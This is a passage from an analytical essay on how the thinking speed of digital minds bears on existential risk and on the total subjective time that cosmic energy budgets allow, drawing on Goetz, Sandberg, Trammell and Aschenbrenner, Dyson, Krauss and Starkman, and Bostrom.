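With a ceiling of 100, the civilisation spends nearly all its time at top speed, so the schedule hardly affects how long it survives. It would last about 330,000 years, compared with Goetz's 2,000. The gain is this large only because his starting risk is so small. At a risk of 0.1% per subjective year, a ceiling of 100 would lengthen the fast schedule's 17 years to just 20.

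### Escape at the speed of light

When Goetz said that two orders of magnitude would be fatal, he had in mind a deadline of about five million years, which is how long he thought life would take to reach another galaxy. He guessed that it might be safe once it got there. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away, so a ship would have to average half the speed of light to arrive in that time.

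The chance of surviving S subjective years at a hazard rate of h per subjective year is e^(−hS). Goetz's gamble gives h = 3 × 10^-8. Over five million years at K = 1, hS is 0.15 and the chance of survival is 86%. At K = 100, the civilisation lives through 500 million subjective years before the ship arrives, so hS is 15 and the chance falls to about 3 in 10 million. Even a ship travelling at almost the speed of light would raise the chance to only about 1 in 1,800. Faster thinking doesn't help, because the speed of light limits how soon the ship can arrive in calendar time.

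His claim is therefore correct given its assumptions, but it depends on the destination. Travelling to a star ten light-years away takes a century at a tenth of the speed of light.

| K | Chance of surviving a 100-year voyage to a nearby star | Chance of surviving a 5-million-year voyage to another galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9997% | 86% |
| 100 | 99.97% | 3 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 97% | practically zero |
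| 1,000,000 | 5% | practically zero |
| 100,000,000 | practically zero | practically zero |

Goetz doubted that other stars would be far enough away to be safe. He suggested that someone might learn to make the Sun explode, or to release the energy at the centre of the galaxy in a blast that spreads at nearly the speed of light. Disease and war could also spread between settlements. One of his readers could not see how anything could wipe out life that had spread so widely. Goetz did not describe a mechanism for either explosion.

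The calculation also overstates the risk to travellers, because it assumes they face every danger at home until they arrive. A ship leaves most of those dangers behind soon after launch. Digital passengers could pause their programs on the way (K = 0), so the trip would add no subjective time. The home civilisation then has to last only until it can launch a ship.

After that, survival depends on whether settlements multiply faster than they fail. Suppose each settlement founds another once a century on average and fails independently at Goetz's rate. At speed K, a settlement fails at a rate of 3 × 10^-8 × K per calendar year, which is less than one failure per century if K is below about 330,000. At K = 1,000, the chance that a settlement and all its descendants eventually die out is 0.3%. At K = 10^8, a settlement would last four months on average, and no fleet limited by the speed of light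 could replace the losses.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg recommended backups of this kind. He said that past civilisations seem to have had a half-life, with a risk of collapse that doesn't appear to rise with age. He inferred that they fell through bad luck rather than gradual decay, and thought the best protection against this was to have other civilisations that could rebuild after a collapse. If risk follows subjective time, some of these backups should also run slowly. At Goetz's rate, a settlement at K = 1 would survive for 33 million calendar years on average, provided its faster neighbours left it alone.

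### Dangers that keep to calendar time

Natural dangers do not speed up with thought, although the argument so far has assumed that every danger does. Faster thinking on Earth does not make an asteroid strike or a volcanic eruption more likely in a given calendar year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the typical survival of mammal species, that natural causes have less than one chance in 870,000 of wiping out humanity in any given year. For cosmic disasters, such as those that cosmic ray collisions might trigger, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* calculates a much lower limit of about one per billion years.

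Faster subjective time helps against such dangers. At K = 1,000, a natural risk of one in 870,000 per calendar year becomes one in 870 million per subjective year. If astronomers spotted an asteroid ten calendar years before impact, the civilisation would have 10,000 subjective years to plan a response, though a rocket sent to deflect it would fly no faster.

Many dangers of human making may also be slow, because building and testing things takes calendar time. Sandberg estimates how many processor steps pass between a command to a machine and its response:

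f × (2L/v + qL),

where f is the number of steps per second, L the size of the machine, v the speed of its signals and q its sluggishness, the time that its moving parts take to respond per metre of size. (His paper divides by f, apparently a misprint.) A faster processor simply waits through more steps. If a robot arm a metre long takes half a second to swing, its controller at K = 10^6 waits nearly six subjective days.

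Smaller machines respond sooner. By the same formula, a one-millimetre arm would take eight subjective minutes to respond, and a one-micrometre arm half a subjective second. Fast minds would therefore prefer very small tools, and they might finish any weapon such tools could make almost as soon as they thought of it. Biology is slower. At K = 10^6, a bacterium that divides every twenty minutes would take 38 subjective years per division, so anyone breeding a deadlier germ would still have to wait for it to grow.

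Evidence arrives slowly too, because fast sensors give only a dim and noisy view of the world. Sandberg adds that faults in a system that interacts with the outside world can take a long time to appear, however fast its processor is, because they depend on outside events. These delays slow the development of safeguards as well as weapons. The dependence on outside events also answers part of Goetz's case. One of his examples of a reckless gamble was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but any risk from an accelerator depends on how many collisions it produces, not on how fast physicists think. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* puts that risk below one in a trillion per year, assuming that nature produces equivalent collisions at least a thousand times as often. Goetz replied to similar estimates that the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger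 than the estimated risk. This is a fair objection, but it applies however fast people think.

How much protection does this slowness give? Suppose that a share s of today's danger keeps pace with thought and the rest stays in calendar time. The hazard rate per calendar year is then

h × ((1 − s) + sK).

If s is 1%, a civilisation at K = 100 has a 74% chance of lasting until a ship reaches another galaxy, rather than 3 in 10 million. But if K goes on doubling every century, the civilisation still lasts only about 2,450 calendar years, instead of 1,780. At high speeds even a small share of fast danger outweighs all the slow danger. For digital minds, that share is unlikely to be zero, because an attack on the computers they run on needs no robot arms or bacteria. Sandberg mentions "Warhol worms", programs that spread across the internet too quickly for people to react.

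Thinking faster would help against slow weapons, though. By Sandberg's figures, a nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington but only five between Islamabad and Delhi, which leaves hardly any time to find out whether a launch was an accident. At K = 1,000, those five minutes would be three and a half subjective days. Sandberg's general principle is that a system becomes more stable when its controller speeds up and less stable when the thing being controlled speeds up, and that nothing changes when both speed up equally. Goetz assumes that the danger speeds up but the controller gets no better at avoiding it.

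### Danger from numbers

Risk might instead depend on the total amount of thinking, N × K, where N is the number of minds and K is their speed relative to a human mind. Goetz expected risk to be proportional to population times technology. If risk depends on N × K, a million minds at human speed would be as dangerous as one mind at K = 10^6, since either could come up with the same number of dangerous ideas per calendar year. A civilisation with a fixed amount of hardware would then face the same risk whether it ran a few fast minds or many slow ones.

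The ceiling of K = 100 would then give no protection either, because owners could keep adding minds after the existing ones reached their top speed. If total thought doubled every century, the expected subjective lifetime would run out after 1,780 years, as in Goetz's original case.

Another forecast ties the risk of extinction to the number of births. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses the doomsday argument, a controversial way of inferring how many people are still to come from how many have already lived. Assuming that about 100 billion people have been born so far and that births hold steady at 140 million a year, it estimates a risk of extinction of about 0.2% per year this century. If digital minds were created a thousand times as fast as babies are born now, a century's worth of births would take about five weeks. If the minds lived indefinitely and made no copies, running them faster would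 add no births and therefore, by this method, no risk.

### When a falling risk leaves a lasting chance

Goetz assumed that the danger per subjective year never falls. Any constant hazard rate eventually destroys a civilisation, however small it is, so the possibility of a lasting future depends on whether the rate declines and how quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the exact condition. If δ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the chance of surviving forever is

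e^(−∫ δ(t) dt), with the integral running from now to infinity.

This is above zero only if the integral is finite. A hazard rate that falls in proportion to 1/t is just too slow, and one that falls as 1/t² is fast enough. (A finite store of energy would end the sum sooner in practice.)

Suppose the rate of catastrophe starts at 0.1% per subjective year. If it falls as 1/(1 + s/100)², where s is the number of subjective years that have passed, the rate summed over all future time is 0.1, and the civilisation has a 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If it falls only as 1/(1 + s/100), the chance of survival is 63% after 10,000 subjective years and 20% after a billion, and it keeps falling towards zero.

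K doesn't appear in either calculation. If the danger declines with the amount of thinking a civilisation has done, a faster civilisation faces the same risks in the same order, only sooner, and has the same chance of surviving them all. Goetz's argument is about calendar years, which matter mainly when something outside the civilisation sets a deadline, such as the arrival of a ship.

Speed changes the odds of survival if safety improves with calendar time. The hazard per subjective year must then fall faster than K grows for the civilisation to have a chance of lasting indefinitely. For example, if the hazard starts at 0.1% and halves every 50 years while K doubles every 100, the total risk is finite and the civilisation has an 87% chance of lasting. If the hazard instead halves every 100 years, the two changes cancel out, the risk stays at 0.1% per calendar year, and catastrophe is eventually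 certain. A ceiling on K helps because once K stops growing, any decline in the hazard faster than 1/t is enough.

### Whether people would make the future safer

Goetz gave reasons to expect no such decline. He argued that even a mature technology would have to be extraordinarily safe, and he knew of no defence that fails less than once in a million times. A reader pointed out that a much less reliable defence would still help. If a gamble has a three-in-a-million chance of ending life, a defence that works two times out of three reduces it to one in a million. The arithmetic is correct, but in Goetz's model tripling the expected subjective lifetime adds only about 160 calendar years if K doubles every century.

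His deeper reason was that such gambles are rational. Someone who maximises expected utility should accept a 1% chance of destroying everything in exchange for a 1% gain in utility, and people who discount the future give little weight to distant events. He thought longer lives wouldn't make people more careful, because they would also have longer to enjoy the benefits.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reply, although they weren't writing about Goetz. In their model, technology keeps making the world more dangerous, but a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. The outcome depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so a rich society has little to gain from more consumption and a great deal to lose in a catastrophe. The planner first lets the risk rise, then spends more and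 more on safety, and the hazard rate falls exponentially, whatever the discount rate. With typical values, including γ = 1.5, they find a 65% chance of lasting survival from today. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard rate falls too slowly or levels off, and catastrophe is certain.

If utility has a ceiling, Goetz's bargain eventually stops being available, because no new gadget can add another 1% to a life that is already nearly as good as possible. This answers his claim that rational agents must destroy themselves, but it doesn't prove that real societies will avoid doing so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research finding that actual spending on safety is far from optimal. In a forum discussion of the earlier work, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries develop dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that this fear doesn't fade as they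 get richer.

Other models are less hopeful about growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses two formulas in which the hazard rate rises with consumption, either slowly without limit or towards a maximum. If either formula held for as long as consumption grew, extinction would be certain. In his earlier solo paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner also warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly. These models differ mainly in how they assume danger responds to wealth, and nobody has data on enough civilisations to decide between them.

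### State risk and transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition risks, which separates the cases where speed helps from those where it hurts. A state risk lasts as long as a situation does, like the risk of nuclear war while nuclear weapons exist. A transition risk comes from making a change, such as deploying a powerful new technology for the first time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to a company that develops AI. If the company slows down, it makes the same progress over more months, which adds state risk but doesn't change the risk of each step forward.

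Trammell and Aschenbrenner put both into one formula, in which the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ. If progress becomes K times as fast and nothing else changes, the total risk of getting from one level of technology to another is multiplied by

K^(ζ − 1).

A pure state risk has ζ = 0, so passing through the dangerous period a thousand times as fast divides the total risk by a thousand. At ζ = 1, each new technology carries a fixed, independent risk, and speed does not change the total. This is Goetz's case, provided that each subjective year brings the same amount of progress. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when they come close together, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next, so speed increases the total risk.

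The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the revision, claims that zero growth is never the safe option once any danger exists. According to a passage it quotes from the paper, however, permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding advanced experiments altogether, and faster growth increases that risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments.

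Sandberg notes that more time to prepare reduces transition risks, while faster development reduces state risks. With ordinary economic growth, people have to trade one against the other, but a civilisation at K = 1,000 could spend 10,000 subjective years preparing for a change and still make it within a calendar decade. This would help most with problems that careful thought can solve. Where people learn mainly from experience with the physical world, Sandberg expects slowing down to help, and extra subjective time does little to make up for results that haven't come in yet.

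A society could also choose which minds to speed up. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a programme that would direct effort towards goals other than accelerating science, without slowing it down. Digital minds could do something similar by giving the fastest hardware to those who work on safety. Competition might have the opposite effect. Sandberg cites a model of a race to build powerful AI in which safety work slows a team down, so rivals tend to neglect it, and knowing each other's progress increases the danger. If inspectors ran at human speed and the engineers they supervised ran at K = 1,000, the engineers would experience eleven subjective months during an eight-hour working day.

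Uneven progress of this kind can turn a safe path into a dangerous one. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology makes the world increasingly dangerous, while separate safeguards reduce the danger in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². Suppose the danger from technology grows as the square root of 1 + t and the hazard rate starts at 0.01% a year. Suppose also that the safeguards improve at the same calendar pace however fast minds run. At K = 1, the chance of surviving forever is 99.98%. If faster minds developed technology a million times as fast (K = 10^6), the chance would drop to 85%, and at K = 10^8 it would be 21%. If K kept doubling without limit, the chance would be zero.

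## Fast or slow: how much subjective time there could be in total

Even a civilisation that avoids catastrophe has limited energy for computation. At the Landauer limit and room temperature, a reference mind uses about 900 joules per subjective year at any speed, so the total subjective time depends on the energy available, not on how fast the minds run. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, enough to run about 10^31 reference minds at K = 1 or 10^25 at K = 10^6. Either population would experience about 10^31 subjective years per calendar year.

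Fast minds need less hardware. At one bit per carbon atom, the memories of 10^31 minds would weigh nearly 3 × 10^20 kilograms, more than a quarter as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid. The memories of the 10^25 minds at K = 10^6 would fit in a diamond cube about four kilometres wide. If material is scarce and sunlight plentiful, speeding up existing minds raises total subjective time, because it uses energy that would otherwise escape into space. The gain ends once the minds use all the available energy.

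Beyond that point, thinking faster can reduce the total subjective time, because fast erasures and fast reversible steps release more heat than slow ones. If reversible steps accounted for all of a civilisation's energy use, thinking twice as fast would halve the subjective time it could get from a fixed store of energy.

### Dyson's slow-thinking scheme

If fast thinking wastes energy, very slow thinking might make a finite supply last forever. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson worked out how, assuming that the universe would keep expanding and cooling, that protons never decay, and that consciousness depends on a brain's structure rather than its material.

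His scheme rests on a scaling hypothesis. Imagine a copy of a living creature in which every energy is multiplied by λ, in surroundings whose temperature is also multiplied by λ. Dyson supposed that the copy would have the same experiences at λ times the speed. Quantum mechanics makes this plausible, because lower energies mean slower changes, but nobody can test it yet. If humans at 300 kelvin have K = 1, a mind at temperature θ has

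K = θ / 300.

Thinking also takes less energy in the cold. Dyson assumed that each moment of consciousness, about a second for a human, produces a fixed amount of entropy, Q. Getting rid of that entropy at temperature θ means giving off kQθ of heat, so halving the temperature halves the energy per thought. Thoughts also come half as fast, which cuts the power to a quarter. A human gives off about 200 watts. At 3 kelvin, the equivalent creature would think a hundred times more slowly and use 0.02 watts.

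Waste heat prevents this from continuing indefinitely. Dyson proved that a radiator containing N electrons can emit at most a power proportional to N × θ³, while the creature produces heat in proportion to Q × θ². As the temperature falls, the radiator's capacity shrinks faster than the heat it has to remove. The lowest workable temperature is about (Q/N) × 10^-12 kelvin. For a society as complex as present humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere, that is 10^-21 kelvin. Once a society reaches its lowest workable temperature, it can't reduce its power any further, so it eventually runs out of energy.

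Dyson's solution was hibernation. The society thinks for a fraction g of the time and sleeps for the rest, but its radiator keeps working throughout. Suppose that g and θ both fall in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the age of the universe. Then

subjective time ∝ ∫ t^(−2α) dt, and energy used ∝ ∫ t^(−3α) dt.

If α is between 1/3 and 1/2, the first integral grows without limit and the second stays finite, so the society lives through unlimited subjective time on a finite amount of energy.

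Dyson chose α = 3/8 as an example. By the time the universe was 10,000 times its present age, the society would be awake about 3% of the time, at 9.5 kelvin, and its average K would be a thousandth. It would have lived through 36 times the present age of the universe since it began. For a society as complex as humanity, the energy needed for all eternity is 6 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in less than five hours. (Dyson says eight.)

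A society that lived forever would also need a growing memory, or it would have to forget its past. Dyson suggested storing information in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, the number of measurable digits in that angle grows with the logarithm of time.

He also considered the opposite strategy, in which minds in a collapsing universe think faster and faster as the background radiation heats up without limit. Keeping pace with the rising temperature would take infinite energy and still give them only a finite amount of subjective time.

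### Krauss and Starkman's objections

The expansion of the universe turned out to be accelerating, which undermines the scheme. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, point out that if the acceleration comes from a constant energy of empty space, the universe never cools below about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin. Every thought then requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts. On Dyson's figures, his 6 × 10^30 joules would give a society like humanity at most 5 × 10^42 subjective years. Because of the radiator limit, these would take about 10^83 calendar years, and matter may have decayed by then.

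Dyson came to accept this point. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites him as saying that his scheme fails if the acceleration continues. Whether it will continue depends on dark energy, whose nature is unknown. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009), however, describes most of the proposed models as dead ends for life.

Krauss and Starkman argue that the scheme would fail even without acceleration. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and has a minimum working temperature of its own. Any clock made of finitely many particles will also eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. Cooling also becomes harder once the wavelength of the heat radiation is much longer than the radiator.

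They argue that reversible computing doesn't make the scheme work, because a civilisation with finite memory has to erase old data to make room for new thoughts. Without erasure it could only reshuffle the same data forever, which they don't count as life. Their most general argument is that any finite system stops computing when it gets cold enough. Such a system has a finite number of states, with an energy gap between the lowest and the next, and when the temperature falls far below that gap, the system can no longer absorb or emit energy.

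Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that the energy-gap argument applies only to digital life. His counterexample was the Black Cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, a living cloud of dust grains that communicate by electric and magnetic forces. As the cloud cools, it spreads out, and the number of quantum states available to each grain grows as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size. The cloud has no fixed energy gap, so it can keep processing information at any temperature.

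This reply answers only the argument about energy gaps. The alarm clock could still fail, and the temperature floor would apply to the cloud too. Dyson also conceded that Krauss and Starkman are right about digital life, so his reply gives no reason to expect unlimited subjective time for a mind that runs on a digital computer. Its future could still be very long, since Krauss and Starkman estimate that the energy supply could support beings with a human metabolism for more than 10^50 years.

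### Waiting for a colder universe

If the total is finite, a civilisation might still increase it by waiting. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) note in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature. The background radiation will cool from about 3 kelvin today to its minimum temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits, so the mass-energy of the Earth would power more computing than that of the whole observable universe could now.

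They call the strategy aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and suggest it could explain why we see no aliens. Older civilisations may have spread through space, secured their territory and gone to sleep. Digital minds could pause, so the wait would take no subjective time. But everyone in the civilisation would have to cooperate, and it would need to keep rivals out of its territory while it slept.

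The full gain of 10^30 is out of reach in practice, because computing heats the computer. If a machine cools only by radiation, its temperature rises as the fourth root of its power, P. The number of bits it erases per second rises as P^(3/4), and the total it can erase with a fixed store of energy falls as P^(−1/4). Thinking a thousand times as fast therefore takes ten thousand times the power and cuts the total amount of thinking to a tenth.

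The table applies this to a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies that converts all its ordinary matter into energy. At today's background temperature, that energy would be enough to erase about 7 × 10^84 bits.

| Working temperature | Calendar years to use the energy | Bits erased | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^-6 K | 10^33 | 3 × 10^90 | 360,000 times |
| 10^-8 K | 6 × 10^44 | 2 × 10^93 | 270 million times |
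| 10^-30 K | about 10^132 | 2 × 10^115 | about 10^30 times |

The first row describes a civilisation that finishes before protons decay, if they last 10^33 years. Sandberg and colleagues give 10^80 bits for this case, apparently by mistake, since their own power and temperature give about 3 × 10^90. They consider 10^-8 kelvin more realistic than the floor, because at lower temperatures memory errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling doesn't prevent. At 10^-30 kelvin, the civilisation would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to escape.

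In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the central claim. They argue that the resource a civilisation uses up is negentropy, the difference between a system's present entropy and its maximum possible entropy. Erasing one bit of data takes one bit of negentropy at any temperature. Waiting seems to help only because Sandberg and colleagues assume that all the entropy has to go into the background radiation.

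It could go elsewhere. Suppose a civilisation controls a hot object and a cold one. An ideal heat engine between them can power the erasures and put the unwanted entropy into the cold object, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased is

(S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

where S is the total entropy of the two objects at the start and S_max is their entropy at the end. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the formula. The present universe is full of such differences in temperature, so a civilisation can use them now without losing anything it could have gained by waiting.

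Waiting does help once everything the civilisation controls has reached a single temperature, T_R. Its only remaining resource is then the contrast with the colder sky. If the sky's temperature is T, that contrast can erase a number of bits proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T).

A civilisation would get 6.7 units if it used the temperature difference between its matter and the sky when the sky was a tenth as warm as the matter. If it waited until the sky was a thousandth as warm, it would get 992 units, about 150 times as many. Even then, it could first trap some background radiation in a box and use that as a new cold object. Bennett and colleagues conclude that aestivation makes sense only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it.

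The rebuttal is convincing for the universe as it is now, and Sandberg confirmed that it summarised his argument fairly. But it uses a simple model, and Bennett and colleagues are unsure whether even the late benefit of waiting would exist in a realistic cosmology. It also gives no reason for a civilisation to think fast. Heat engines approach ideal efficiency only when they run slowly, so running them faster would yield fewer erasures from the same negentropy.

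### Cosmic totals

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates how many operations all the matter within our horizon could have performed since the Big Bang. He multiplied the matter's total energy, including mass energy, by the quantum speed limit and the age of the universe, t. The result is about (t/t_P)² operations, or 10^120, where t_P is the Planck time. The same region could store 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity can also store information.

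Lloyd's total is an upper limit on the computing that could have been done so far, and reaching it would have taken a computer made of all the matter in the visible universe. The same reasoning gives a finite total for the final stages of a collapsing universe, which supports Dyson's view that a mind could not fit an endless life into those stages by thinking faster.

The future budget is the 1.35 × 10^120 bits that Krauss and Starkman calculated in 2004. The two totals are close because both depend on the square of a cosmic timescale, the age of the universe for the past total and its expansion time for the future one. In their model, collecting the energy in one place allows more computation. Computers that stayed where they found their matter and sent home only their results would process about a sixth as much before the expansion cut them off.

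The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more modest estimate to show how much would be lost by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster contains 10^13 stars, that molecular computers around each star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and that a human mind needs 10^17 operations per second. The supercluster could then support 10^38 minds at a time, so each century of delay loses about 10^38 human lives. If only biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, each second of delay still loses more than ten trillion lives. The computing power he assumed for each star could support 10^27 reference minds, a ten-thousandth of what the Sun could support at the Landauer limit.

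| Budget | Main assumption | Subjective years for reference minds |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun for another 5 billion years | Landauer limit at room temperature | 7 × 10^40 |
| Bostrom's supercluster for 10 billion years | Molecular computers around every star | 10^50 |
| A supercluster's ordinary matter at 10^-8 K | All matter becomes energy, after a long wait | 6 × 10^69 |
| Krauss and Starkman's future limit | Energy from all reachable matter, at the temperature floor | 4 × 10^96 |
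| Lloyd's total for the past | All matter computes at the quantum limit | 3 × 10^97 |

The last two rows are useful only as limits that nobody could exceed without new physics. Bostrom's figure is closer to a forecast, because it relies on hardware that engineers have at least outlined. None of the figures depends on K.

### When speed still pays

Speed can affect a civilisation's share of the budget. Bennett and colleagues argue that even matter that has settled at a single temperature is useful, because a civilisation can use it to build containers for background radiation. Rivals would therefore have a reason to claim matter early. A civilisation that thought slowly to save energy could lose both its territory and the saved energy to a faster one.

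The expansion of the universe sets another deadline. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg said that other clusters of galaxies will be out of reach in a few hundred billion years. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach 36 times as much mass as probes at half the speed of light, and nearly 70,000 times as much as one supercluster contains. Fast thinking could shorten the research and so allow an earlier launch, after which the settlers could think as slowly as they liked.

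Stars also use up fuel while a civilisation sleeps. This loss is serious if the civilisation can use only starlight, but small if it can convert matter completely into energy, because a star radiates away less than 0.1% of its mass over its lifetime.

The case for waiting reverses if dark energy grows stronger with time, because the temperature floor then rises instead of staying constant, and a joule powers more thought early than late. Krauss and Starkman found that computing where the energy is collected could then be as much as 10^10 times as efficient as sending the energy home first.

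With a fixed deadline, running faster increases total subjective time only up to a point. A civilisation cooled by radiation gets the most subjective time by spreading its energy evenly over the time it has, and the total is then proportional to the fourth root of that time. With a ten-thousandth of the time, it would have to use energy ten thousand times as fast and would still get a tenth of the subjective years.

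The strongest reason not to wait is that some hazards accumulate with each calendar year. Even if the full gain of 10^30 were available, a civilisation that had to survive 1.4 trillion years to get it would benefit on average only if its risk of destruction stayed below about one in 20 billion per year. But haste also does harm if it makes a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years.
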